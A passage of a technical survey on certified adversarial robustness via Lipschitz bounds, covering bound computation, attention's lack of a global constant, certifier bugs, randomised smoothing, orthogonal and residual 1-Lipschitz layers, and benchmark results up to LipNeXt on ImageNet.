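|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 0.118 | 0.236 |
| Product with last-layer rows | 0.158 | 0.316 |
| True global constant | 0.236 | 0.471 |
| Slopes within a ball | 0.277 | 1 |
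| Distance at which the margin reaches zero | 0.277 | 1 |

The local theorem is exact at both points because the network is linear all the way to the boundary. In other cases it can certify less than the true limit. For the margin 1 − ReLU(100(t − 0.01)), whose slope at the clean image is zero, it certifies a change of 0.01, while the true limit is 0.02. A gradient penalty can be small at such a flat spot even when the margin falls steeply nearby, but the theorem always accounts for that fall because its bound covers every slope in the ball.

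The local theorem needs a guaranteed bound on the gradients throughout a ball, computed again for every input, whereas the global theorem needs a single number computed once after training. Hein and Andriushchenko derive the local bound for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer. Within a ball of radius R, the input to a hidden unit can vary by at most R times the length of its weight vector, which gives a lowest and a highest possible slope for that unit. They insert the worst of these slopes into every term of the gradient's length. Their local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones. With more layers, they say, almost every path through the network needs separate treatment, and the computation grows rapidly. They also proposed the cross-Lipschitz penalty on the gradients of the gaps, which Jakubovitz and Giryes later compared with their own penalty.

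### Attention has no Lipschitz constant

The global certificate requires a finite L, which is easy to establish for most standard layers. Tsuzuku and colleagues list the rules for combining the layers' constants. The constants multiply when one function follows another, add when a network sums two branches, and combine as √(L₁² + L₂²) when it concatenates two outputs.

Dot-product attention breaks this scheme. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that it has no global Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm. Take the simplest case, in which each token in the sequence is a single number. The output for token i is a weighted average of all the tokens, and softmax computes the weight on token j from the score a·xᵢ·xⱼ, where a is a learned number. If xᵢ is 0, all the scores are 0, every token gets the same weight, and the output is the plain average.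 Now change xᵢ slightly. The weights shift towards tokens of one sign, and they shift faster the more spread out the tokens are. The derivative of output i with respect to xᵢ is

a · (variance of the tokens) + 1/N,

where N is the number of tokens. For a = 1 and the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the derivative is 67. For 0, 100 and −100 it is about 6,667. Since nothing limits the variance, nothing limits the derivative. Adding bias terms does not help.

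Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs lie in a bounded range, but the constant depends on the range. Newhouse and colleagues used such a constant to bound their transformers, and their bound grew to 10²⁶⁴ once activations could leave the range.

Kim and colleagues instead replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between the two tokens after each is multiplied by a weight matrix. Both tokens must use the same matrix, because with two different matrices the layer again has no Lipschitz constant. Their bound for this L2 attention grows slightly faster than √N, where N is the sequence length. For 1,000 tokens and attention heads of dimension 64, it is about 74 times a factor that depends on the norms of the weight matrices, and a transformer has many such layers.

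Brau and colleagues describe other replacements, including a method that rescales the attention scores during training. LipsFormer, a vision transformer, uses scaled cosine similarity in place of the dot product. It also replaces layer normalisation, which divides by the spread of a token's entries, so its amplification grows without limit as the spread approaches zero. As of late 2026, they know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

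Text also needs a different measure of distance, because an attacker changes words, not pixels. According to Brau and colleagues, Abad Rocamora and colleagues bound each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to a version of the Levenshtein distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. One forward pass then certifies robustness to a number of edits instead of to perturbations within a radius ε.

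### How much the product wastes

Even when every layer has a finite Lipschitz constant, the product of these constants is a loose bound for the whole network, because neighbouring weight matrices usually stretch different directions most. An activation layer can only rescale coordinates, as Scaman and Virmaux point out, so it can do little to align these directions.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much this matters for certificates by splitting the gap between the certified radius and the nearest adversarial example into three factors, using a small convolutional network for MNIST. The right-hand column shows results for the same network trained with a loss that enlarges the certified radius.

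| Factor | Ordinary training | Training for the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Computed bound over the global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global constant over the local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Remaining distance to the nearest adversarial example found | 1.82 | 1.15 |
| Median certified radius | 0.012 | 1.02 |

For the ordinary network, the median adversarial example was 0.97 away, about 80 times the certified radius. Nearly all of that gap came from the looseness of the computed bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the true constants from the steepest gradients they could find. These estimates may be too low, so 39.9 may overstate how loose the product bound is. They still suggest that using the exact global constant would have enlarged the ordinary network's certified radii by a factor of at most 40, and the trained network's by at most 1.42. Better estimation is therefore most useful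 for networks trained without regard to the certificate.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

An exact method has to find the on-off pattern of the hidden units that makes the Jacobian's spectral norm largest. Twenty hidden units have about a million patterns, and 100 units have about 10³⁰. Scaman and Virmaux proved the problem NP-hard by showing that a solver for it could also minimise concave quadratic functions on a hypercube, which was already known to be NP-hard. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists the exact methods that researchers have tried since, including mixed-integer programming and branch and bound, which discards groups of patterns that cannot contain the maximum. All take exponential time in the worst case.

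SeqLip, Scaman and Virmaux's refined bound, reduces the search by treating neighbouring matrices in pairs. It divides the stretching of each inner matrix equally between the two pairs that contain it and finds the worst pattern for each pair separately. The two-layer example has only one pair, and SeqLip returns the true constant, 3. For layers of more than about 20 units, Scaman and Virmaux replace the full search with gradient ascent. Ascent came within 1% of the worst pattern's value wherever they could check, but it may miss that pattern, so the result is an estimate and not a proven bound.

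### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives a guaranteed bound without searching through the activation patterns. It relies on the slope of a ReLU always lying between 0 and 1. If a unit's input changes by v, its output changes by an amount a between 0 and v, so a(v − a) ≥ 0 whatever the unit's state.

In the two-layer example, let the input change by (s, t). The inputs to the two units change by 2s and t, their outputs change by some a and b, and the scores change by a and 3b. The slope condition gives a(2s − a) ≥ 0 and b(t − b) ≥ 0. To prove that the Lipschitz constant is at most 3, one has to show that 9(s² + t²) is at least a² + 9b². The difference between them is

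(a − 2s)² + 5s² + 2a(2s − a) + 9(t − b)² + 18b(t − b).

Every term is at least zero, which completes the proof. The multipliers 2 and 18 in front of the slope conditions make it work.

LipSDP searches for such multipliers. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) writes out the condition for any number of layers. All the weight matrices and multipliers go into one large matrix, and the bound L holds if that matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the smallest L for which suitable multipliers exist is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem solvable in polynomial time. In the example, LipSDP lowers the bound from 6 to 3.

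The original method also allowed the multipliers to form a full matrix linking different units, but other researchers found counterexamples to that version. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) therefore uses one multiplier per unit.

Polynomial time is still slow for a large network. According to ul Abdeen and colleagues, the time for the semidefinite step in training grows with the cube of the number of hidden units, so ten times as many units take about a thousand times as long. They speed up this step by splitting the problem into a smaller one for each layer. But the optimum for each layer is the square of that layer's spectral norm, so solving the split problem exactly gives the product of the layers' spectral norms again.

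*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reviews several later methods that keep more of LipSDP's tightness. ECLipsE produces bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's, and EP-LipSDP keeps LipSDP's optimal bound while turning the problem into an eigenvalue problem. But according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, methods based on LipSDP were still much less scalable than multiplying the layers' norms as of early 2025.

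### When the certifier is wrong

A certificate divides by L, so a value of L that is too small makes the certified radius too large. Power iteration never overestimates the spectral norm, so any error it makes is in this direction. In the two-layer example, one round from a vector with equal entries gives 1.84 and 2.86 instead of 2 and 3. The product is 5.28 instead of 6, and the radius at (1, 1) rises from 0.118 to 0.134. This radius is still valid because the product bound was loose and the boundary is 0.277 away. Networks trained for the certificate have much tighter bounds, so the same kind of error is more likely to make their certificates false.

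Tsuzuku and colleagues deal with this by adding an error term to the power iteration result. With one random start, the corrected value has at least about a 20% chance of being an upper bound. With 128 random starts, the probability that the largest corrected value is not an upper bound is below 10⁻¹².

Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm of a matrix W from above and needs no random start. Each round replaces the current matrix, initially W, with its transpose times itself, which squares every singular value. After n rounds, the Frobenius norm of the result is at least its spectral norm, so taking the square root of that Frobenius norm n times gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of W. The bound tightens quickly because the largest singular value dominates the others more strongly with each round. For W = diag(2, 1), the bound is 2.236 with no rounds, 2.031 after one and 2.001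 after two.

Programming errors can do far more damage than an early stop. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a published certifier by Leino and colleagues. They trained an MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy without robustness training. Then they repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which leaves the network's outputs essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the test images it had certified.

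The cause was a constant, 10⁻⁹, that the program added to the vector's length before dividing by it in each round of power iteration, to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights are tiny, the vector is much shorter than 10⁻⁹, so the division leaves it too short and the estimated norm comes out far too small. Anyone who publishes a network could use this to make it look robust.

Tobler and colleagues found two more flaws in the certifier. It certified, at every radius, any input whose scores were all equal, although such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find one by gradient descent. In a network with weights near 10⁻³⁸, rounding made the Lipschitz bound exactly 0, so the certifier accepted every output.

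They then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in prover checks code against a mathematical specification. The certifier uses Gram iteration and calculates with exact fractions instead of rounded decimals. They applied it and the original program to the same fully connected networks, trained with Leino and colleagues' method. The accuracies are in per cent.

| Data | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Certified, Dafny program | Certified, original program | Time to compute the bounds |
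|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4 | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.41 | 17 minutes |
| FashionMNIST | 89.1 | 0.25 | 79.54 | 79.57 | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 36.17 | 19 hours |

The proven program loses at most about 0.2 percentage points of certified accuracy and, once it has computed the bounds, takes about 8 milliseconds per prediction. Its certificates are also fairly tight. At a radius of 0.3, it certified 95.74% of the MNIST predictions, and the attacks that Tobler and colleagues tried failed on only 1.72 percentage points more.

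The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Its specification also assumes exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds at every step, so the proof does not quite cover the running system.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives the same kind of certificate without any bound on the network's own Lipschitz constant. It builds a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class under the noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Moving the input by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noise by r/σ standard deviations, and this limits how fast any class's probability can change. Brau and colleagues state the limit as a Lipschitz bound. Let Φ⁻¹ be the function that converts a probability into the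 matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. Then Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the network. The difference between two classes has a constant of at most 2/σ, and dividing the margin by it gives the radius

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The method works even for networks with attention layers, since it uses only their predictions. But the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the original network, and no formula gives p_A and p_B, so the program has to estimate them by running the network on many noisy copies of each input. The guarantee therefore holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and a higher level takes more copies.

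## Networks built to a fixed Lipschitz constant

If a network's layers are built so that they cannot increase the distance between two inputs, its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 whatever weights it learns. The certified ℓ2 radius is then the margin divided by √2, which takes one forward pass to compute, whereas randomised smoothing needs many noisy copies of the input.

Networks with such tight limits tend to underfit. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, trained MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 500 units and penalised the product of the layers' norms. Strengthening the penalty enlarged the certified radii up to a point, beyond which it only lowered clean accuracy on both training and test images. Adding layers helped little.

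A function with a small Lipschitz constant can classify a set of images correctly if those of different classes are far enough apart. If they are always more than c apart, the function can take the value 1 or −1 at each image, depending on its class, and fall linearly to 0 at a distance of c/2. Its slope is 2/c, and every image has a certified radius of c/2. Huster and colleagues found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. A radius of 2.29 is therefore possible for those images, about 16 times the radius of 36/255 that most papers report. The function would probably do badly on new images, as Huster and colleagues acknowledge, but it shows that the limit on these networks comes from their layers and not from the small constant itself.

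### How ReLU shortens the gradient

With two classes, the sign of a single score can decide the prediction. If the score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, its absolute value at x is at most the distance from x to the decision boundary, so it certifies the prediction against any smaller perturbation. Brau and colleagues point out that the best possible score is the signed distance to the boundary, whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. Where the gradient is shorter, the score grows more slowly than the distance and the certificate underestimates it.

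Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of each weight matrix and by the diagonal matrix of ReLU slopes. If every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1, none of these steps can lengthen the gradient, so later steps cannot restore the length lost when an inactive ReLU sets an entry to zero.

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that certain networks must be linear if their gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. The theorem applies when every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the activation function acts on each unit separately, never decreases and has slopes of at most 1. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all meet these conditions on the activation function.

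The theorem rules out even the absolute value. A classifier would need this function if one class lay between −1 and 1 and the other on both sides, since the ideal score would be |x| − 1. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using the column (1, −1) as its first weight matrix and the row (1, 1) as its second, each with a spectral norm of √2. Dividing each matrix by √2 reduces its norm to 1 but changes the output to |x|/2, so every certificate is half as large as it could be.

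Huster and colleagues prove a similar result for norms that measure perturbations in ℓ∞. They follow the network's output along a line and add up the sizes of the changes in its slope, plus the size of the slope at each end. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at both ends, so the sum is 4. If the product of the layers' norms is k, this sum is at most 2k, so a ReLU network needs k ≥ 2 to compute |x|. A zigzag with n corners and slopes of ±1 needs k ≥ n + 1, although its true Lipschitz constant is 1.

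Anil and colleagues saw the same conflict when they trained MNIST networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10 and measured the spectral norm of the Jacobian at the training images. In the ReLU network, this norm reached only about 8. As they tightened the limit, more of the network's units stayed active for nearly every image, which preserves the gradient but makes those units linear. In the worst case, about 10% of the units were always active.

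### Sorting the activations

Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with GroupSort, which splits a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only reorders values, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix and the gradient keeps its norm. They call the version with groups of two MaxMin. It replaces each pair (a, b) with its maximum and minimum.

A network with MaxMin activations can represent the absolute value function exactly using weight matrices of norm 1. The first matrix maps x to (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the second matrix, the row (1, −1)/√2, gives |x|.

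The weight matrices can also shorten the gradient, because a singular value below 1 shrinks any component in its direction. Spectral normalisation allows this because it sets only the largest singular value to 1. Anil and colleagues prove that if a network with spectral norms of at most 1 has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, matrices whose singular values all equal 1 can replace its weight matrices without changing the function. They therefore use Björck orthogonalisation to keep the matrices orthogonal. Parseval networks take one small step towards orthogonality after each update. Anil and colleagues run two or three full iterations in every forward pass, differentiate through them, and run 15 or more at the end of training.

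To measure how much each change helps, they used the Wasserstein distance between two sets of points, which is the largest difference in average score that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce between them. A more expressive network gets closer to the true value but cannot exceed it. In one test, the true value was 1 and the ideal function was a cone over a 512-dimensional space. Seven-layer networks reached 0.49 with ReLU, 0.88 with MaxMin and 1.00 with full sorting of each layer.

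In another test, three-layer networks compared real MNIST images with images from a generator:

| Activation | Spectral normalisation | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 |
| GroupSort, groups of four | 1.64 | 2.31 |

Each change raises the estimate, and together they more than double it. The true distance is unknown here, so even 2.31 may be far too low.

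With sorting, a network can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. Anil and colleagues prove this with a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which applies to a family of functions that meets two conditions. The family must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its members. Also, for any two points and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, it must contain a function that takes those values at those points. Networks with sorting meet the first condition because sorting the outputs of two networks placed side by side gives their maximum and minimum. They meet the second because a linear function can take the two required values.

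The proof limits the sum of absolute weights in each row after the first layer, not the spectral norm. Stacking two matrices that act on the same input leaves their row sums unchanged but can raise the spectral norm from 1 to √2. Anil and colleagues therefore left open whether GroupSort networks with spectral norms of 1 can also approximate every such function, though they found no function that these networks failed to fit.

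### Building orthogonal matrices

Designers have since found many ways to produce matrices whose singular values all equal 1 or are at most 1. Most of these methods train an unrestricted matrix θ and compute the weights from it by a fixed formula.

The Cayley transform starts from A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is −A. The weight matrix is

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

For any vector v, the product v·Av is zero, so (I − A)v and (I + A)v have the same length. Since W maps (I + A)v to (I − A)v, it preserves length and is therefore orthogonal. If A is a 2×2 matrix with off-diagonal entries 0.5 and −0.5, W is a rotation by about 53 degrees.

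The matrix exponential turns the same A into an orthogonal matrix through the series

W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

In the same 2 × 2 example, the result is a rotation by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. A program has to cut the series short, and stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix that stretches every vector by 0.8%, so the layer is no longer quite 1-Lipschitz.

Almost-orthogonal rescaling, or AOL, avoids both the inverse and the series:

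W = θ D^(−1/2),

where D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. The matrix D − θᵀθ then has no negative eigenvalues, because each diagonal entry is at least as large as the absolute values of the rest of its row combined. It follows that W cannot lengthen any vector. For θ = diag(2, 1), AOL gives the identity matrix, while spectral normalisation gives diag(1, 0.5). The result is orthogonal only if the columns of θ are at right angles to each other. Otherwise some singular values fall below 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report that training tends to make AOL layers nearly orthogonal anyway.

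The results below also include LOT, which uses θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2), the orthogonal matrix closest to θ, and BRO, which uses I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ. The BRO matrix reverses every vector in the column space of θ and leaves vectors orthogonal to that space unchanged.

Sedghi and colleagues used the Fourier transform to split a wrap-around convolution into small matrices, one per frequency. Applying the Cayley, LOT or BRO formula to each matrix makes the whole layer orthogonal. The resulting kernel usually covers the entire image, so the network has to transform its activations to frequencies and back in every layer, even at test time. SOC, the convolutional version of the exponential, computes the exponential series by applying repeated convolutions to each input. According to Brau and colleagues, its weights cannot be computed once and stored, so each prediction takes longer when the series has more terms.

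Larger batches reduce the relative slowdown in training, because the program computes W once per update whatever the batch size. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) found that a training step on small photographs of pets took 2.36 times as long as in an unconstrained network when each batch held 30 images, and 1.09 times as long when it held 100.

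### Moving along the orthogonal matrices

An optimiser can also update W directly and keep it orthogonal at every step. An ordinary gradient step does not preserve orthogonality. For example, if W is the identity matrix and the loss gradient G has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), a step of size 0.1 gives a matrix with the rows (0.9, −0.1) and (0, 1), which is not orthogonal.

Optimisation on the set of orthogonal matrices takes two steps instead.

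1. Remove the part of the gradient that points away from the set: g = G − W(WᵀG + GᵀW)/2.
2. Move along the set: W ← W exp(−αWᵀg), where α is the learning rate.

The matrix Wᵀg is skew-symmetric, so its exponential and the new W are both orthogonal. In the example, g has the rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and a step of size 0.1 rotates W by 0.05 radians.

Brau and colleagues know of no method of this kind that works directly on convolution kernels, so a network that uses one needs another way to combine information from different pixels.

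### Residual layers that keep ReLU

ReLU can also work in a 1-Lipschitz network if the layer has a residual connection, which carries the input past the activation. The layer computes

x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖₂².

If two inputs differ by d, the ReLU outputs differ by DWd, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1, and the layer's outputs differ by (I − τWᵀDW)d. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖₂², so those of I − τWᵀDW lie between −1 and 1. The layer therefore cannot increase the distance between two inputs, a guarantee that a standard residual block lacks.

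With a single input, W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|. This is consistent with the theorem of Anil and colleagues, which covers only plain stacks of weight matrices and activations. In a residual layer, the input that ReLU would discard still reaches the output. With W = (−1, 1)/√2, the layer computes the maximum and minimum of two inputs, as MaxMin does.

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove that these ResNets can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set, if their width and depth can grow without limit. The networks can exactly represent every 1-Lipschitz function made of finitely many linear pieces, because any such function is the maximum of several minima of linear functions, and the layers can compute maxima and minima.

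The theorem does not limit the norm of the first linear map, but excludes networks whose overall constant exceeds 1. Networks used in practice limit this norm, and Murari and colleagues say that their theory does not show that those networks are universal. Their second theorem covers this case with a modified design that inserts suitably limited linear maps between the residual layers. For inputs with d values, a width of d + 3 is enough. The network keeps a copy of the input in d units, uses two more to compare linear pieces, and stores the largest minimum so far in the last unit. Every network of this design is 1-Lipschitz, but the number of layers may be very large, and the paper includes no experiments.

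The theory is weaker for networks with several outputs, such as classifiers. Anil and colleagues prove universality for these networks when distances are measured in ℓ∞. For ℓ2, the multi-output theorem of Murari and colleagues does not guarantee that the approximating networks are 1-Lipschitz.

Two residual designs are common. CPL sets the step size τ to 2/‖W‖₂² and estimates the norm by power iteration. SLL gives each hidden unit its own step size, using the diagonal matrix from AOL, and doesn't need the norm.

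### Losses that enlarge the margin

An ordinary network can always lower its cross-entropy loss by scaling up its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot. Increasing the margins for some images may reduce them for others, so the loss determines where the network uses its limited slope. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to the margin can have valid certificates that are close to zero.

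To certify an image at radius ε, the margin must exceed √2 Lε. One common loss therefore subtracts an offset m from the score of the correct class before applying cross-entropy, usually with m = √2 Lε, and divides all the scores by a temperature t:

loss = t · cross-entropy((f(x) − m e_y)/t, y).

For a 1-Lipschitz network and ε = 36/255, m is 0.2. With two classes, the loss falls at a rate of 1/(1 + exp((margin − m)/t)) as the margin grows. At t = 1, this rate is 0.52 for an image with a margin of 0.1, which is not certified, and 0.31 for one with a margin of 1, which is. At t = 0.1, the rates are 0.73 and 0.0003, so training concentrates on the uncertified image. At a higher temperature, training keeps enlarging margins that are already sufficient. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

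Leino, Wang and Fredrikson proposed a different approach in 2021, which Brau and colleagues describe. It adds an extra class, ⊥, for abstaining, whose score is the second-highest class score plus √2 Lε. The prediction is certified at radius ε exactly when its score is higher than that of ⊥, so ordinary cross-entropy on all the scores, including that of ⊥, trains the network to be both correct and certified. In the two-layer example, where L is 3 and the scores at (1, 1) are 2 and 3, the score of ⊥ is 2.42 for ε = 0.1, and the prediction stands. For ε = 0.25 it is 3.06, and the network abstains.

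Later losses apply the margin more selectively. EMMA sets the offset according to the current closest competing class, instead of requiring the full margin against every class. The logit annealing loss, introduced with BRO, gives less weight to images whose margins already comfortably exceed the target.

### Certified accuracy on small images

In 2024, Prach and colleagues compared the memory use, speed and certified accuracy of 1-Lipschitz layers. According to Murari and colleagues, residual layers performed better and used fewer computing resources. Brau, who took part in the 2024 comparison, and colleagues decline to rank the layers because the best choice depends on the memory, architecture and radius.

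The table combines Hu and colleagues' own results with figures they collected from many papers. LiResNet is an earlier residual network that estimates its layers' norms by power iteration and penalises their product. BRONet uses the BRO formula. Certified accuracy is in per cent at three ℓ2 radii, with pixel values between 0 and 1. None of the networks was trained on generated images.

| Data | Network | Weights (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
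|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SOC | 27 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LOT | 18 | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CPL | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
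| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cayley | 21 | 43.3 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | AOL | 136 | 43.7 | 33.7 | 26.3 | 20.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL | 236 | 47.8 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
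| TinyImageNet | SLL | 1,100 | 32.1 | 23.2 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| TinyImageNet | BRONet | 75 | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| TinyImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

These radii are small. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.65/255, less than one step on the usual 256-level scale.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 has risen by nearly 12 points since the Cayley network of 2021, and clean accuracy by more than 10. At 108/255, the largest radius, AOL certifies 49.0% of images, more than any later network in the table, but its clean accuracy is the lowest on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert, who designed AOL, also introduced the temperature into the offset loss to improve results at large radii, so AOL's lead may come from the loss rather than the layer.

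Differences in size and training make it hard to attribute the other gains to particular layers. CPL used 236 million weights to reach about the same certified accuracy at 36/255 as LOT with 18 million. Hu and colleagues also list results for seven kinds of layer in networks of 59 to 83 million weights, all trained with generated images as extra data. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 85.4% to 87.2% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 76.4% to 78.3%, so with comparable size and data, the choice of layer changed each by about two points.

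### LipNeXt and ImageNet

LipNeXt combines optimisation on the set of orthogonal matrices with a network that has neither convolutions nor attention. Each block does the following.

1. Add a learned value for each position in the image.
2. Multiply the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Move a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions, and leave the rest in place.
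4. Multiply by Rᵀ and then by another orthogonal matrix, and add a bias.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

The absolute value has a slope of 1 or −1, so it preserves the gradient's norm. It is not monotonic, so the theorem of Anil and colleagues does not apply to it.

Channel shifts replace convolution, and Hu and colleagues argue that a shift is the only single-channel convolution that preserves every distance. Such a kernel must be orthogonal to every shifted copy of itself. For example, the kernel (a, b) has inner product ab with its copy shifted by one place, so one weight must be 0 and the other ±1, which is a shift with a possible change of sign. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel also lowered it, to 79.0%, possibly because the network then loses information about absolute positions.

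Large networks use small learning rates, so each update is tiny and the optimiser can compute the matrix exponential with a short series. If the Frobenius norm of the update A is below 0.05, the series stops after the A²/2 term. The resulting factor can stretch a vector by at most about two parts in ten million. These errors accumulate, so once per epoch the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

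On eight H100 GPUs, an ImageNet epoch took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with one billion weights and 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million. BRONet's Fourier transforms need high-precision complex numbers, while LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. Brau and colleagues see a risk in training at such low precision, because the validity of the Lipschitz constant then depends on rounding throughout training as well as in the certifier.

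The accuracies below are in per cent. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius, so each has its own clean accuracy.

| Network | Weights | Clean, for 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Clean, for ε = 1 | Certified, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
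| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At ε = 1, the larger LipNeXt certifies 8 percentage points more of the images than LiResNet, the only earlier Lipschitz network compared at that radius, which had about a fortieth as many weights. At ε = 36/255, LipNeXt leads the version of BRONet that used no generated images by 3.6 points, but leads the version that used them by only 0.5 points. On a 224 × 224 colour image, an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.66/255.

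Earlier Lipschitz networks soon stopped improving as they grew, according to Hu and colleagues, but LipNeXt kept improving. On 400 ImageNet classes at ε = 1, quadrupling the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped less, raising certified accuracy from 22.4% with 8 blocks to 26.2% with 32, and accuracy was still below 27% with 128. On CIFAR-10, the larger network did better at 36/255 but worse at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting on a small data set.

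### Certificates for every pixel

Massena and colleagues used 1-Lipschitz networks for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to each pixel of an image. They replaced the layers of DeepLabV3, a standard convolutional network for this task, with 1-Lipschitz ones.

Each pixel has its own margin and therefore its own certified radius. But the Lipschitz constant limits the total change in the output, so a single perturbation can flip a group of pixels only if its squared length is at least the sum of their squared radii. The certificate adds up the squared radii from smallest to largest and counts how many fit within the squared budget. If four pixels have radii of 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09 and the budget is 0.1, the squared radii of the first three add up to 0.0083, which is below 0.01, but adding the fourth gives 0.0164. At most three of these pixels can change at once, although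 each of the four could change on its own.

On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, the network had a certified pixel accuracy of 81.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 and 77.3% at 0.17. Prediction and certification together took about 0.1 seconds per image. SegCertify, a version of randomised smoothing for segmentation, reached 83.1% and 84.8% at the two radii but took about a minute per image, so Massena and colleagues ran it on only 100 images.

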